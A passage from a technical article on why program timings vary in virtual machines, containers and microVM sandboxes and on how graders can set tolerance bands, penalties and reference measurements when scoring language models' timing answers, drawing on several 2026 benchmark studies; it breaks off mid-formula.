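Because the TSC of a current x86 chip keeps its rate when the core's frequency changes, the number of ticks that a piece of code takes is

ticks = core cycles × (TSC frequency / core frequency).

The table applies this to a loop that needs 3.5 billion core cycles on a machine with a 2.5 GHz TSC.

| Core frequency | Core cycles | Elapsed time | TSC ticks |
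|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 GHz | 3.5 billion | 1.00 s | 2.5 billion |
| 2.8 GHz | 3.5 billion | 1.25 s | 3.125 billion |
| 2.5 GHz | 3.5 billion | 1.40 s | 3.5 billion |

Dividing the ticks by 2.5 billion gives the correct elapsed time in each row. Treating the ticks as cycles underestimates the cycle count by 29% at 3.5 GHz and 11% at 2.8 GHz. The two counts match at 2.5 GHz, so someone who checks the method on a machine with turbo switched off will not notice the mistake.

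The same program on the same machine also has two correct durations, 1 second and 1.25 seconds, and CPU time differs in the same way. If the grader took its reference measurement at 3.5 GHz and accepts answers within 10%, it accepts 0.9 to 1.1 seconds and rejects a correct measurement made at 2.8 GHz. The cycle count, by contrast, is 3.5 billion both times. (An instruction count is also independent of the frequency.)

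This is exact only for code that does not wait for memory, because main memory does not slow down with the core. If a 0.4-second sort at 3.5 GHz spends 0.1 seconds waiting for memory, only the other 0.3 seconds depend on the core's frequency. At 2.8 GHz the sort takes 0.3 × 1.25 + 0.1, or 0.475 seconds. That is 19% longer instead of 25%, so the ratio of the sort's time to the loop's falls from 0.40 to 0.38.

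On older hardware, the measured elapsed time could itself be wrong. Amsden explains that on chips whose TSC changed rate with the core, software could know the TSC's rate only to within a range while the frequency was changing. A signal that stops an overheating processor could also stop its TSC, and there was typically no way to detect this afterwards. If the TSC stopped for 0.1 seconds during the sort, a clock that relied on it would measure 0.1 seconds too little.

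### Telling the causes of a slow run apart

For a single-threaded program in an otherwise idle guest, elapsed time is roughly the sum of CPU time, steal and the time the program sleeps. If other programs are busy in the guest, elapsed time also includes the time spent waiting for them. The table shows what `three_times` should return for a job that normally takes 0.4 seconds. It assumes the sizes given above, a guest with one virtual processor, and a guest kernel that subtracts steal from CPU time.

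| Cause | Elapsed time | CPU time | Steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.40 s | 0.40 s | 0 |
| Another virtual machine gets half of the processor | 0.80 s | 0.40 s | 0.40 s |
| A host quota of 50 ms in every 100 ms | 0.75 s | 0.40 s | 0.35 s |
| Another program in the guest gets half of the processor | 0.80 s | 0.40 s | 0 |
| The job waits 0.4 s for a disk | 0.80 s | 0.40 s | 0 |
| The sibling hardware thread is busy | 0.64 s | 0.64 s | 0 |
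| The core runs at 2.8 GHz instead of 3.5 GHz, with no memory waits | 0.50 s | 0.50 s | 0 |
| A neighbour fills the shared cache | 0.475 s | 0.475 s | 0 |
| In a nested microVM, the cloud's hypervisor takes half of the time | 0.80 s | 0.80 s | 0 |

High steal time means the host left the virtual processor waiting to run. These waits appear as gaps between successive clock readings in a tight loop, and the spacing of the gaps can distinguish a CPU quota from a busy neighbour on the same host.

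If elapsed time is well above CPU time and steal is near zero, the cause is inside the guest or in its input and output. The waiting time in `/proc/self/schedstat` helps tell these apart, because it rises when another program uses the processor but not when the job sleeps until a disk responds.

When elapsed time equals CPU time and steal is zero, you can't tell from these three numbers whether the run was slow. A job with 0.50 seconds of both elapsed and CPU time might have run at a lower frequency, or it might normally need 0.50 seconds. You can only detect a slowdown by comparing the run with an earlier one, or with code whose speed is known.

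Short test loops can narrow down the cause if the disturbance lasts long enough to affect them. The chain of dependent additions slows down if the core's frequency falls. A loop of many independent additions slows down then too, and also when the sibling thread is busy, because both threads use the same arithmetic units. If both loops run at their usual speed and only a loop over a large array is slow, the likely cause is contention for the shared cache or memory bandwidth. If the hypervisor stops a nested microVM, all three loops take longer, but the stop also leaves gaps between clock readings, which a lower frequency does not.

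In a container, the waiting time in `schedstat` and the throttled time in `cpu.stat` take the place of steal time. They distinguish delays caused by a CPU quota from delays caused by busy neighbours better than steal time does.

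## Timing noise measured in evaluation sandboxes, and what reduces it

Quotas, neighbouring workloads, frequency changes and cold caches can all affect the same run, and their combined effect is hard to predict from their individual sizes. Researchers who score model-written code by its speed have measured it directly by timing unchanged programs repeatedly. They found moderate noise on isolated processors, and so much on a busy shared machine that a single measurement there means little.

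### Unchanged code in a local sandbox

The most detailed measurements come from Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They trained language models by rewarding correct, fast solutions to programming-contest problems. They scored a program's speed by ranking its running time on each test input against those of human-written solutions, then averaging the percentiles. Scores range from 0% for a program that is the fastest on every test to 100% for one that is always the slowest.

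At first, the generated programs ran in a local sandbox on the machines that also ran the language model. The sandbox used Bubblewrap, a tool that isolates processes with the same kernel features that containers use. A single Python process ran all the tests for a program, so imported modules and cached data could carry over from one test to the next.

Across 425 reruns of unchanged code on 23 problems, or about 18 per problem, the best and worst scores for the same problem were 41.2 percentage points apart on average. Any two of those runs usually differ by less. The standard deviation was 11.0 points, so two runs would differ by about 12 points on average if the noise were normally distributed. A 12-point difference is enough to move a program into or out of the fastest 30%, a threshold that some of the rewards used.

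In the local sandbox, heavier tests also did not consistently take longer than lighter ones. For each rerun, Chambon and colleagues fitted a line to predict a test's new duration from its stored one. The line should always slope upward, because a test that needs more work should take longer every time. On 18 of the 22 problems with enough data, it sloped upward in some reruns and downward in others.

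Of 724 timing jobs, 294 failed to finish even with no added load. That number rose to 613 when background programs demanded twice the machine's processor capacity.

The alternative was a remote service that runs each test in its own sandbox on isolated processor cores. The researchers used 36,660 pairs of local and remote durations to try to convert local durations into the service's. They tested a proportional formula, a power law, a straight line with a fixed term and a polynomial, fitting each to all problems but one and predicting the durations for the remaining problem. Every formula did worse than predicting the average duration.

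A grader therefore can't assume that a fixed factor converts timings from a busy machine to those from a quiet one. But this evidence comes from one heavily loaded training cluster, and timings in a local sandbox on an otherwise idle machine could be much more consistent.

### Drift in an isolated service

The same kind of test gave far steadier results in the remote service. Chambon and colleagues reran the human solutions to 33 problems about 20 times each. Runs lasted 160 milliseconds on average, and repeated measurements of the same run had an average standard deviation of 12.4 milliseconds. The percentile scores had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 11.0 in the local sandbox.

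The service also changed over longer periods. Human solutions that had been timed earlier took systematically different times when they ran again, which can happen when a provider changes the hardware, the load or the sandbox software. A proportional term and a fixed term described the change well:

new duration = 0.6306 × stored duration + 52.9 ms.

This formula models the drift between two periods but not the random variation between runs, which remains after the correction.

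By the formula, a run with a stored duration of 100 milliseconds now takes 116, and a run of one second now takes 684. Runs shorter than 143 milliseconds have become slower and longer ones faster, so no single factor can convert old durations into new ones. The ratio between the two example runs has fallen from 10 to 5.9. On problems left out of the fit, adding the fixed term to a purely proportional correction reduced the typical error from 54.0 milliseconds to 13.9.

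The correction raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means both put the programs in the same order. Some bias remained. In a check with one model-written program per problem, the average score was 48.3% against fresh human timings, 67.9% against uncorrected stored ones and 39.4% against corrected ones. The corrected comparison therefore made the programs look about nine points faster than they were.

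When the researchers repeated the calibration, the proportional term was almost the same (0.6243) but the fixed term had fallen to 38 milliseconds, which lowered the predicted time for the 100-millisecond run from 116 to 100 milliseconds.

Such a small shift can greatly change a strict score. In one analysis, Chambon and colleagues kept a model's programs and their measured durations unchanged and lowered only the fixed term used for the human solutions, by about 15 milliseconds. The share of programs that counted as both correct and among the fastest tenth fell from 38.8% to 1.2%. Many programs had nearly the same duration, close to the threshold, so a small change in the reference moved most of them across it.

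### Apparent and real speedups

*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four benchmarks that compare the speed of short Python functions. For every task, each benchmark supplies an ordinary solution and a second that is supposed to be faster. EffiBench and Mercury had timed each program only once, and the other two had used five or six runs.

Le and colleagues ran both solutions to each of the 1,538 tasks 30 times. The supposedly faster solution was significantly faster in 94 tasks, or 6.11%. Even that figure may be too high. At the usual 5% significance level, without correcting for the number of tests, chance alone would produce roughly 38 to 77 such results if none of the solutions were faster.

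Noise was only part of the problem. The researchers examined 308 of the other tasks by hand. In 99 of them, the second solution contained no meaningful improvement; one only reordered some conditions. The remaining 209 had a plausible improvement, but the tests were too small to reveal it. For example, a program that needs n² steps instead of n³ saves 48 steps on an input of size 4, or far less than a microsecond in compiled code, but 999 million steps on an input of size 1,000.

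*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks models to speed up existing software in 60 tasks, accounts for timing noise in its scoring rule. Before the evaluation, the researchers timed each original program against itself in 50 pairs of runs. Without noise, the ratio of the two times in each pair would be 1. They used the 99th percentile of these ratios as the task's noise floor. The floors ranged from 1.04 to 1.13, so on the noisiest tasks an unchanged program could appear 13% faster because of noise alone.

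For each submission, the grader also makes five interleaved pairs of runs and raises the threshold if these runs are noisier than the noise floor. In one published example, the threshold rose from 1.076 to 1.261. A noise level that the grader measured weeks earlier can therefore be far too low when it grades a submission.

Six models made 1,080 attempts, and 774 produced correct programs. Of these, 237 were at least as fast as the original but did not exceed the threshold. In one such case, GPT-6 Astra had timed its change on a task of its own, and the duration dropped from 1.54 seconds to about 15 milliseconds. On the benchmark's workloads, the program was only 1.146 times as fast, just under the threshold of 1.157. The model's clock was probably accurate, but its test did not represent the program's normal work.

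The benchmark classed another 208 correct programs as slower than the original, but that figure is less reliable. Any speed ratio below 1 counts as a slowdown, with no margin for noise, and the benchmark uses each program's worst ratio among several workloads. If an unchanged program is equally likely to measure slightly faster or slightly slower on each of three workloads, its worst ratio will be below 1 seven times out of eight. Some slowdowns are too large to be noise, such as a C++ image parser that ran at 0.03 times its original speed.

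### Longer workloads

A fixed error is a smaller share of a longer run. The original contest tests in Chambon and colleagues' work took 88 milliseconds on average, so the service's typical variation of 12.4 milliseconds is 14% of that time. The same variation would be 1% of a run lasting 1.24 seconds.

The researchers therefore generated larger inputs. The slowest 5% of tests took at least 0.145 seconds with the original inputs and at least 1.296 seconds with the new ones. The human solutions' run times varied enough to rank the solutions on at most 3.8% of the problems under the original tests, and on 48.2% under the new ones. Larger inputs help both by lengthening run times and by widening the gap between good and bad algorithms.

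A longer run does not remove proportional errors, such as the slowdown from a lower core frequency. It is also more likely than a short run to exhaust a CPU quota.

A sandbox's time limit may rule out a larger input. Timing many repetitions of a small input reduces the clock's error just as a larger input would, but it does not increase the better algorithm's relative advantage.

### Repetition and fresh sandboxes

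Averaging n independent runs divides the random error by √n, so 30 runs reduce it by a factor of about 5.5. But the runs are often not independent. For example, a neighbour that is busy for ten minutes slows every run in that period.

Suppose the error of each run has a correlation of r with the error of the run before it, and that the correlation fades at the same rate over later runs. Then n runs are worth about

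n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. With r = 0.8, 30 runs are worth only 3.3. Spreading the runs over several hours lowers the correlation, which makes the average more reliable without adding any runs.

Some timing errors stay constant for as long as a sandbox exists. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noise within a container from noise across containers. Noise within a container comes from the scheduler and the language interpreter, and varies from run to run. Noise across containers comes from the state of the processor and from where the program's data lies in memory, which affects how well the data fits into the caches. It shifts all the runs in one container together, so repeating the program there cannot average it out.

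Let w be the standard deviation within a container and a the standard deviation across containers. With n runs in each of m fresh containers, the standard error of the overall average is

√( a²/m + w²/(m × n) ).

If run times have a standard deviation of w = 2% within a container and a = 3% between containers, the mean of 100 runs in one container has a standard error of 3.0%, almost all of it from the variation between containers. Spreading the 100 runs evenly across ten containers reduces the standard error to 0.97%.

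Sarıkayak and colleagues use this approach in a benchmark of 102 optimizations from three Python libraries. They run each workload in several fresh containers.

1. It chooses how many function calls to time together, so that the clock's resolution does not matter. This happens once per workload.
2. In each container, it runs the workload until recent durations have settled, because early runs include one-time costs such as loading modules and filling caches.
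3. It repeats the measurement until the 90% confidence interval is narrow enough relative to the average.
4. It accepts a difference only if the interval is narrow enough and the difference is at least twice as large as the noise.

The number of runs in the third step depends on the workload's noise. If single runs vary by 5% and the interval can be at most 2% wide in total, the procedure requires (2 × 1.645 × 5/2)², or about 68 runs. If they vary by 1%, the same formula gives three runs, although three runs are too few to estimate the noise well.

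Fresh containers on the same busy host share its load, temperature and frequency, so using them doesn't remove the timing errors those conditions cause. Sandboxes restored from one Firecracker snapshot may also share interpreter state. If a Python interpreter was already running when the provider took the snapshot, every copy has the same memory addresses inside the guest and the same random seed for hashing strings. Starting a new Python process in each copy normally changes both.

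### Minimum or median

After several runs, the program has to combine the durations into one answer. Suppose five runs of the sorting code take 0.40, 0.40, 0.41, 0.52 and 0.80 seconds, and the last two are slower because other programs interrupted them.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 s |
| Median | 0.41 s |
| Mean without the fastest and slowest run | 0.44 s |
| Mean | 0.51 s |

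Interruptions can only lengthen a run, so the minimum of repeated runs is the best estimate of how long the code takes when nothing disturbs it. Python's `timeit` documentation recommends the minimum for this reason. The minimum requires only one undisturbed run, whereas the median requires more than half of the runs to be undisturbed.

The minimum has weaknesses too. It tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so a model's best of 100 runs will be lower than a grader's best of five. It also favors runs made while the processor was at its highest turbo frequency. If the clock jumps backwards or briefly runs slow, the minimum will be the faulty measurement.

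A disturbance that affects every run, such as a CPU quota that each run exhausts, distorts both.

The minimum is suited to measuring how fast the code can run on this machine, while the median is suited to measuring how long a user will typically wait. Wang and colleagues use a 20% trimmed mean of five runs after two warm-up runs, a compromise that limits the effect of a single extreme value.

### Interleaved pairs

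The order of the runs matters when comparing the speed of two programs. Suppose program A takes 0.40 seconds and B takes 0.50, so the true ratio is 1.25. A script runs A ten times and then B ten times, and the core's frequency drops from 3.5 to 2.8 GHz just as B starts. Each run of B then takes 0.625 seconds, and the measured ratio is 1.56.

If the script alternates between A and B instead, the drop affects half the runs of each. Both programs in a pair run at nearly the same time, so every pair gives a ratio of 1.25 except one that straddles the change. Taking the median of the ratios keeps that pair from affecting the result.

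Always running program A before program B leaves a small bias if the machine is slowing down steadily. If each run is 1% slower than the one before, B looks about 1% slower than it is. The order A, B, B, A removes this error, because both programs then run at the same average position in the sequence.

Pairing removes only disturbances that affect both programs alike, so contention for the shared cache can still distort the ratio. Pairing also does not help measure absolute durations.

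The same principle applies to comparing many models. Chambon and colleagues shuffled the tests for all the models' programs and ran them in the service at the same time, together with the human solutions. Scores from different occasions are hard to compare. One model scored 41.1% in one measurement campaign and 6.0% in another on the same strict measure, which counts correct programs among the fastest tenth, because the state of the service and the calibration differed. The ranking of the models within a campaign was much more stable.

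### Calibration programs

A grader can also correct its measurements by timing a program with a known duration in the sandbox. If the program normally takes 1.00 seconds and now takes 1.25, the grader divides its other measured durations by 1.25.

One program is enough only if the disturbance is purely proportional. Finding a fixed term as well requires at least two programs of different lengths. Suppose two programs with stored durations of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds now take 116 and 684 milliseconds. The proportional term is then (684 − 116)/900, or about 0.631, and the fixed term is 116 − 0.631 × 100, or about 53 milliseconds.

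Noise in the calibration runs carries over into these estimates. If both measurements vary by 12.4 milliseconds, the estimate of the fixed term varies by about 14 milliseconds, nearly the size of the shift that cut a score from 38.8% to 1.2%. Reducing this uncertainty to 1 millisecond requires about 190 runs of each program. Chambon and colleagues considered running calibration programs continuously during training. They noted that too few runs give a noisy estimate, while too many slow the real work by competing with it for processor time. They concluded that such programs were better suited to detecting problems than to correcting each measurement.

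Running a calibration program regularly can reveal slowdowns that an error count misses, because a service can slow down while still returning correct results. But the calibration program has to resemble the program under test. A loop of additions, for example, detects a lower CPU frequency but not another workload on the same machine that uses up the memory bandwidth. The relation between two environments can also be too irregular for any calibration to work, as it was in the failed conversions from the local sandbox.

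### Dedicated processors and resource limits

If the operator reserves whole cores for a sandbox, its programs no longer wait for programs outside the sandbox, and no outside program runs on the second hardware thread of the same core. This removes the largest interruptions. The sandbox still shares the last-level cache, memory bandwidth and the chip's power budget with programs on other cores.

Even on the remote service's isolated cores, repeated measurements still typically varied by 9%. Wang and colleagues also ran their tasks on dedicated cores, and they obtained the floors of 1.04 to 1.13 only after excluding 15 candidate tasks for excessive noise. Reserving an entire physical machine would remove interference from neighbours, but not the frequency changes that the program causes by heating the chip.

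Resource limits can affect even evaluations that involve no timing. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of each task's specified processor and memory allowance to no limit. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a limit than under strict enforcement. This is a difference in tasks solved rather than program run time, so it doesn't measure timing noise.

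Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of attempts ended in an infrastructure error, compared with 0.5% without a limit. These errors often occurred because a container briefly exceeded its memory limit and the system killed it. Raising the limit to as much as three times the specified resources reduced errors but did not significantly change the success rate. Above that level, the model also solved tasks with methods that had needed too much memory under the lower limits. In a similar test on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

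A model that loads a large input to make a timing run longer may exceed the memory limit and lose the measurement. Anthropic recommends specifying a container's guaranteed resources separately from the limit at which the system kills it, with some room between the two.

### Counting instructions instead of time

Processors can count the instructions that a program executes. On Linux, the `perf` tool reads this counter:

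```
perf stat -e instructions:u python3 sort.py
```

The suffix `:u` excludes the kernel's instructions from the count. The count does not depend on the processor's frequency, and it stops whenever the program stops, so quotas and steal time don't affect it. A slow cache makes instructions take longer but does not increase the count.

Repeated runs of a single-threaded compiled program on the same input usually give counts that agree to within a small fraction of a percent. Python programs vary more, partly because each process uses a new random seed for hashing strings. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` to a fixed value removes that source of variation.

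The price of this stability is that the count leaves out much of what determines a program's speed:

- **The cost of each instruction.** A division takes longer than an addition, and a read from main memory can take hundreds of cycles.
- **Waiting.** A program that sleeps for a second, or waits for a disk or a lock, executes almost no instructions in that time.
- **Work outside the program.** With `:u`, a system call adds only the few instructions that start it, although the kernel or gVisor's Sentry may work on it for a microsecond.
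- **Parallelism.** Four threads that share a job execute about as many instructions in total as one thread, even if they finish in a quarter of the time.

A program's instruction count can fall sharply without the program running any faster. Suppose a program adds up 80 million integers of 4 bytes each, and memory delivers 10 gigabytes a second. The data takes 32 milliseconds to arrive. At 3.5 GHz and one addition per cycle, the arithmetic takes only 23 milliseconds and overlaps with the reading, so the program takes about 32 milliseconds. A version with vector instructions adds eight integers at once and needs roughly an eighth of the instructions, but it also takes about 32 milliseconds because it waits for the same data.

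Chambon and colleagues mention this departure from real time as a reason instruction counts do not directly provide a training reward for speed. The counts are more useful for detecting small changes in the same program. If a new version executes 2% more instructions of the same kind on the same input, the counter shows the increase immediately, while detecting it by timing might take hundreds of runs on a noisy machine.

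### Where the counters are available

A program in a sandbox often can't read the hardware counter. The operator may still be able to count the program's instructions from outside.

| Setup | From inside the sandbox | From the host |
|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Only if the operator allows it; Docker's default filter blocks the system call | Yes, for the container's control group |
| gVisor | No; the Sentry does not support the system call | Yes, for the sandbox's threads |
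| Firecracker on Intel processors | Normally no; Firecracker hides the counters from the guest | Yes, for the virtual processor's thread, including the guest kernel's work |
| Ordinary cloud machine | Depends on the provider and the machine type | Not available to the customer |
| WebAssembly engine | No instruction for it | Some engines count WebAssembly instructions themselves |

`perf` relies on the `perf_event_open` system call. Even where no filter blocks the call, a kernel setting in `/proc/sys/kernel/perf_event_paranoid` may reserve it for privileged users. If the processor or the hypervisor doesn't offer the counter, `perf` prints `<not supported>` instead of a number. If the kernel or a filter refuses the call, it returns a permission error, so the program can usually distinguish the two causes.

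Access to hardware performance counters varies widely among cloud providers. Bare-metal machines, which have no hypervisor, normally expose all of them. Virtual machines may expose a basic set or none, and some providers offer the counters only on certain machine types or on request. An evaluation provider that runs containers or microVMs inside a rented virtual machine can count their instructions from there only if the cloud provider exposes the counters to that machine.

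Software can count instructions without hardware support. Valgrind, a tool for analysing programs, translates a program's machine code as it runs and adds its own counting code. This works in many sandboxes that hide the hardware counters, if the tool is installed or can be downloaded. Programs commonly run tens of times more slowly under Valgrind. With a 50-fold slowdown, the 0.4-second sort takes 20 seconds, which may exceed the sandbox's time limit. The count also covers only the program's own instructions, so it again omits the work of the kernel or the Sentry.

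## Which timing answers can be graded in each sandbox

A timing question is gradable if an honest measurement usually falls inside the grader's tolerance band and an uninformed guess usually does not. The band has to be wide enough to allow for measurement noise but narrow enough to exclude most lucky guesses. For some questions no width does both, and which questions these are depends largely on the sandbox.

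### Tolerance bands and guessing odds

Suppose a model can tell from the code only that a program takes between 0.05 and 5 seconds, and picks a value from that range at random, evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the grader accepts answers within a factor b of the reference measurement, and the range spans a factor R, the guess is right with probability

p = 2 ln b / ln R.

The range spans a factor of 100. On a log scale, a band of 1.25x either way covers 9.7% of that range (0.446/4.605), and a band of 2x either way covers 30%. For the 0.4-second sort, these bands run from 0.32 to 0.5 seconds and from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

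A model that actually takes the measurement can still miss the band. The table assumes that the model's measurement and the grader's reference have independent errors of the same size, normally distributed on a log scale.

| Standard deviation of one measurement | Inside a 1.25x band | Inside a 2x band |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 57% | 99% |
| 50% | 25% | 67% |
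| (Uninformed guess) | 9.7% | 30% |

With 10% noise, the narrow band works well for separating measurements from guesses. With 20% noise, the grader needs the wide band, which lets nearly a third of guesses pass. With 50% noise, neither band works, because a careful model fails too often.

A blind guess about which of two programs is faster is right half the time, but a blind guess at the ranking of four programs is right only about 4% of the time, because there are 24 possible orders. A ranking can be graded only if the differences in running time between the programs exceed the measurement noise. Even among 102 code changes that developers had labelled as performance improvements, Sarıkayak and colleagues could confirm a faster running time in only 93.1%. Some of the others may have saved memory instead.

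### Penalties and confidence thresholds

If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. This is worse than abstaining when L exceeds p/(1 − p), which is 0.11 points for the 1.25x band, 0.43 for the 2x band and 1 for ordering two programs.

The penalty also has an upper limit. If an honest measurement is right with probability q, reporting it raises the expected score only while L is below q/(1 − q). With 10% noise and the narrow band, that limit is 7.7. Any penalty between 0.11 and 7.7 therefore discourages guessing without discouraging measurement.

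*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same arithmetic for questions in general. The prompt names a confidence threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A penalty of 0.11 corresponds to a threshold of 9.7%, the guessing probability itself. (For t = 0.75 the preprint gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

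A threshold of 0.5, with a penalty of 1, suits many timing questions. Under the assumptions above, a guess then loses 0.81 points on average and an honest measurement gains 0.77. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 and the same measurement loses 0.15 points on average, so a model that correctly judged its own noise would abstain even though it had measured properly.

In the preprint's journal successor, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to such rules. They gave four frontier models 4,326 factual questions with the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

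The scores improved when each model generated two independent answers and abstained if they disagreed. In a timing question, a model can likewise measure twice and abstain if the results differ by more than the band. This detects noise, but not a clock that runs at the wrong rate, since both measurements then contain the same error.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule and cautions that it provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. That estimate is easier to make for a timing question than for a birthday recalled from memory, because the model can run a program ten times and measure how much the durations vary.

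Other work suggests the wording of the rule may matter more than the number in it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model weighed the penalty, at least for small models.

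*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Some paraphrases worked much better. *I-CALM* (2026) also states payoffs in the prompt, and according to Moon, it found models far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. An evaluator should therefore try several wordings on each model before interpreting its abstentions.

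### When a guess is not uninformed

The guessing odds apply to a model that knows the duration only to within a factor of 100. Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, show that some models can do much better. In their benchmark, PreRun, the model predicts how long a deep-learning job will take from a description that includes its hardware and settings, without running anything.

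On 16 text-generation jobs, all of Claude Opus 5.5's predictions were within a factor of two of the measured time. None of the predictions from Qwen3.5-9B or GPT-OSS-120B came that close. Claude's average error was 19%, and it fell to 8.2% when the prompt included five measured examples.

For a predictor that good, a 2x band is useless because guessing always succeeds and no penalty can deter it. The result does not hold for every kind of job. On 41 runs that timed only part of the text-generation process, 22% of Claude's predictions without examples were within a factor of two. The 16 jobs also used only two small models on one type of graphics processor, which the prompt named.

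An evaluator can measure the guessing rate by asking the same questions with code execution switched off. If the model's answers often fall inside the band, the band has to be narrower or the question has to change. Not naming the hardware in the question makes guessing harder, and so does drawing the amount of work at random when the sandbox starts. The evaluator should also keep reference times from earlier questions out of the prompt, since even five examples can make guesses much more accurate.

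PreRun asks for predictions rather than measurements. A brief search found no published evaluation that requires a model to measure and report a running time. In the code-optimization benchmarks, the model submits a program and the grader times it, so nothing checks any duration the model mentions.

### Which answers are gradable where

The table assumes that the grader takes its reference in the same type of sandbox. "Frozen" means that the clock does not advance while a program computes, in a sandbox without input or output.

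| Kind of answer | Container with a CPU quota | gVisor | Firecracker | Coarse or frozen clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | If runs are long or fit in one budget; throttling can reverse short ones | Yes, if the gap exceeds the noise | Yes, if the runs alternate, so that steal affects both | Coarse: yes, with repeats. Frozen: no |
| Ratio | From CPU time, or from runs of ten seconds or more | Yes, from elapsed time | Yes, after a warm-up run | Coarse: yes, with repeats. Frozen: no |
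| Growth rate | From CPU time, because throttling distorts short elapsed times | Yes, if inputs are large enough to outweigh fixed costs | Yes, if inputs are large enough | Coarse: yes, with large inputs. Frozen: no |
| Duration over a second | Yes, if the reference has the same quota | Yes, barring a clock reset | Yes, if steal is low or steady | Coarse: yes. Frozen: no |
| Duration under a millisecond | Yes, from the fastest of many short batches | Yes, as an average over repeats | Yes, as an average over repeats | Coarse: only as an average over many repeats. Frozen: no |
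| CPU time | Yes, because the kernel leaves out the stops | For one thread with a core to itself, over a second or more | If the guest kernel subtracts steal and nobody pauses the machine | If the runtime has a separate CPU clock |
| Cycle count | If the operator allows access to the counters | Not directly, because the Sentry lacks the system call | Not directly, because the counters are normally hidden | No in browsers and WebAssembly |
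| Calendar time | Yes, from the host's clock | Yes, because the clock follows the host's | After a fresh boot; after a restore, only if something corrects the clock | To within one step, or the time since the clock last moved |
| Duration across a pause | Yes, because the host's clock keeps running | Yes, because the monotonic clock counts the gap | Plain pause: yes. Snapshot: only with a corrected clock | Coarse: as for the underlying clock. Frozen: no |

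Several of these entries are open to dispute.

**Ratios under a quota.** In the throttling example, elapsed times for the same two jobs gave ratios of 8.75, 10 and 4.4. If the grader's reference is the true ratio of 5, a 1.25x band accepts 4.4 and rejects the other two. If the reference is 8.75, from the grader's own elapsed times, the band accepts 10 and rejects 4.4. All three ratios were actually measured, so whether an answer passes depends on luck. Asking for the ratio of CPU times, or using much longer jobs, avoids this.

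Users experience elapsed time, which is a reason to ask for it. That works if the question also fixes the starting conditions, for instance that the sandbox has been idle for a full period before each run.

In gVisor, `process_time()` can overcount CPU time, so a grader who calls it in the same sandbox may get the same wrong value as the model. If a sort that needs 0.4 seconds of CPU time gets only half of a core, both may read 0.8 seconds, while the host's accounting gives 0.4. The item then seems gradable, but a model that recognized the overcount and corrected for it would be marked wrong. The grader should take the reference from the host and use the question in a sandbox only after checking that the host and sandbox figures agree there. If the question is what `process_time()` returns, the reading inside the sandbox is the right reference.

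**Cycle counts.** If a program reports time-stamp counter ticks as cycles, its count in the earlier example is off by a factor of 1.4 at 3.5 GHz. That error is within a 2x band but outside a 1.25x band. At 2.8 GHz the factor is 1.12, which is within both bands.

Where the counters are hidden, a model with a compiler can estimate the core's frequency from a chain of dependent additions, then multiply it by the program's running time to estimate the cycle count. On a quiet machine, this estimate could easily fall inside a 1.25x band, so abstaining isn't the only right answer for table entries marked "Not directly". The grader has to check whether the estimate works in that sandbox.

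**Durations across a snapshot.** In the Firecracker example with a three-hour gap, the sandbox ran for 15 seconds while 10,815 seconds passed outside. These values differ by a factor of 721, so no sensible tolerance band covers both. A question about how long the program ran is gradable because the monotonic clock gives 15 seconds. A question about how much time passed outside the sandbox is gradable only if something has corrected a clock or the program can read the host's clock. "How long did the timer run?" could mean either, so it should not appear in an evaluation.

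**Dates.** The tolerance for a date is a fixed number of days or minutes rather than a multiple of the correct value. A model that knows only the year and guesses a day at random will be within one day of the right date 0.8% of the time. But many system prompts include the date, so a model may answer correctly without reading the clock.

Asking only for the date also lets a broken clock pass. If a restored sandbox runs three hours slow and the question comes at a random time of day, the clock still shows the right date seven times out of eight. Asking for the time to within two minutes exposes the error.

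### Taking the reference measurement

The reference timing should come from the same sandbox as the model's measurement, and from about the same time. Chambon and colleagues found no formula that converted durations measured in a busy local sandbox into those measured on an isolated service, and the service's own timings also drifted between periods.

1. The grader warms up the program and then runs it ten times before the model starts, leaving no output where the model could read it.
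2. The model does its work and answers.
3. The grader runs the program ten more times.
4. If the durations before and after differ by much more than their usual variation, the grader discards the item, because conditions changed while the model was working.
5. Otherwise the grader takes the average of the 20 logarithms as the centre of the band and sets the band's width from their spread.

For a band that contains about 95% of single honest runs, the factor is

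b = exp( k × s × √(1 + 1/n) ),

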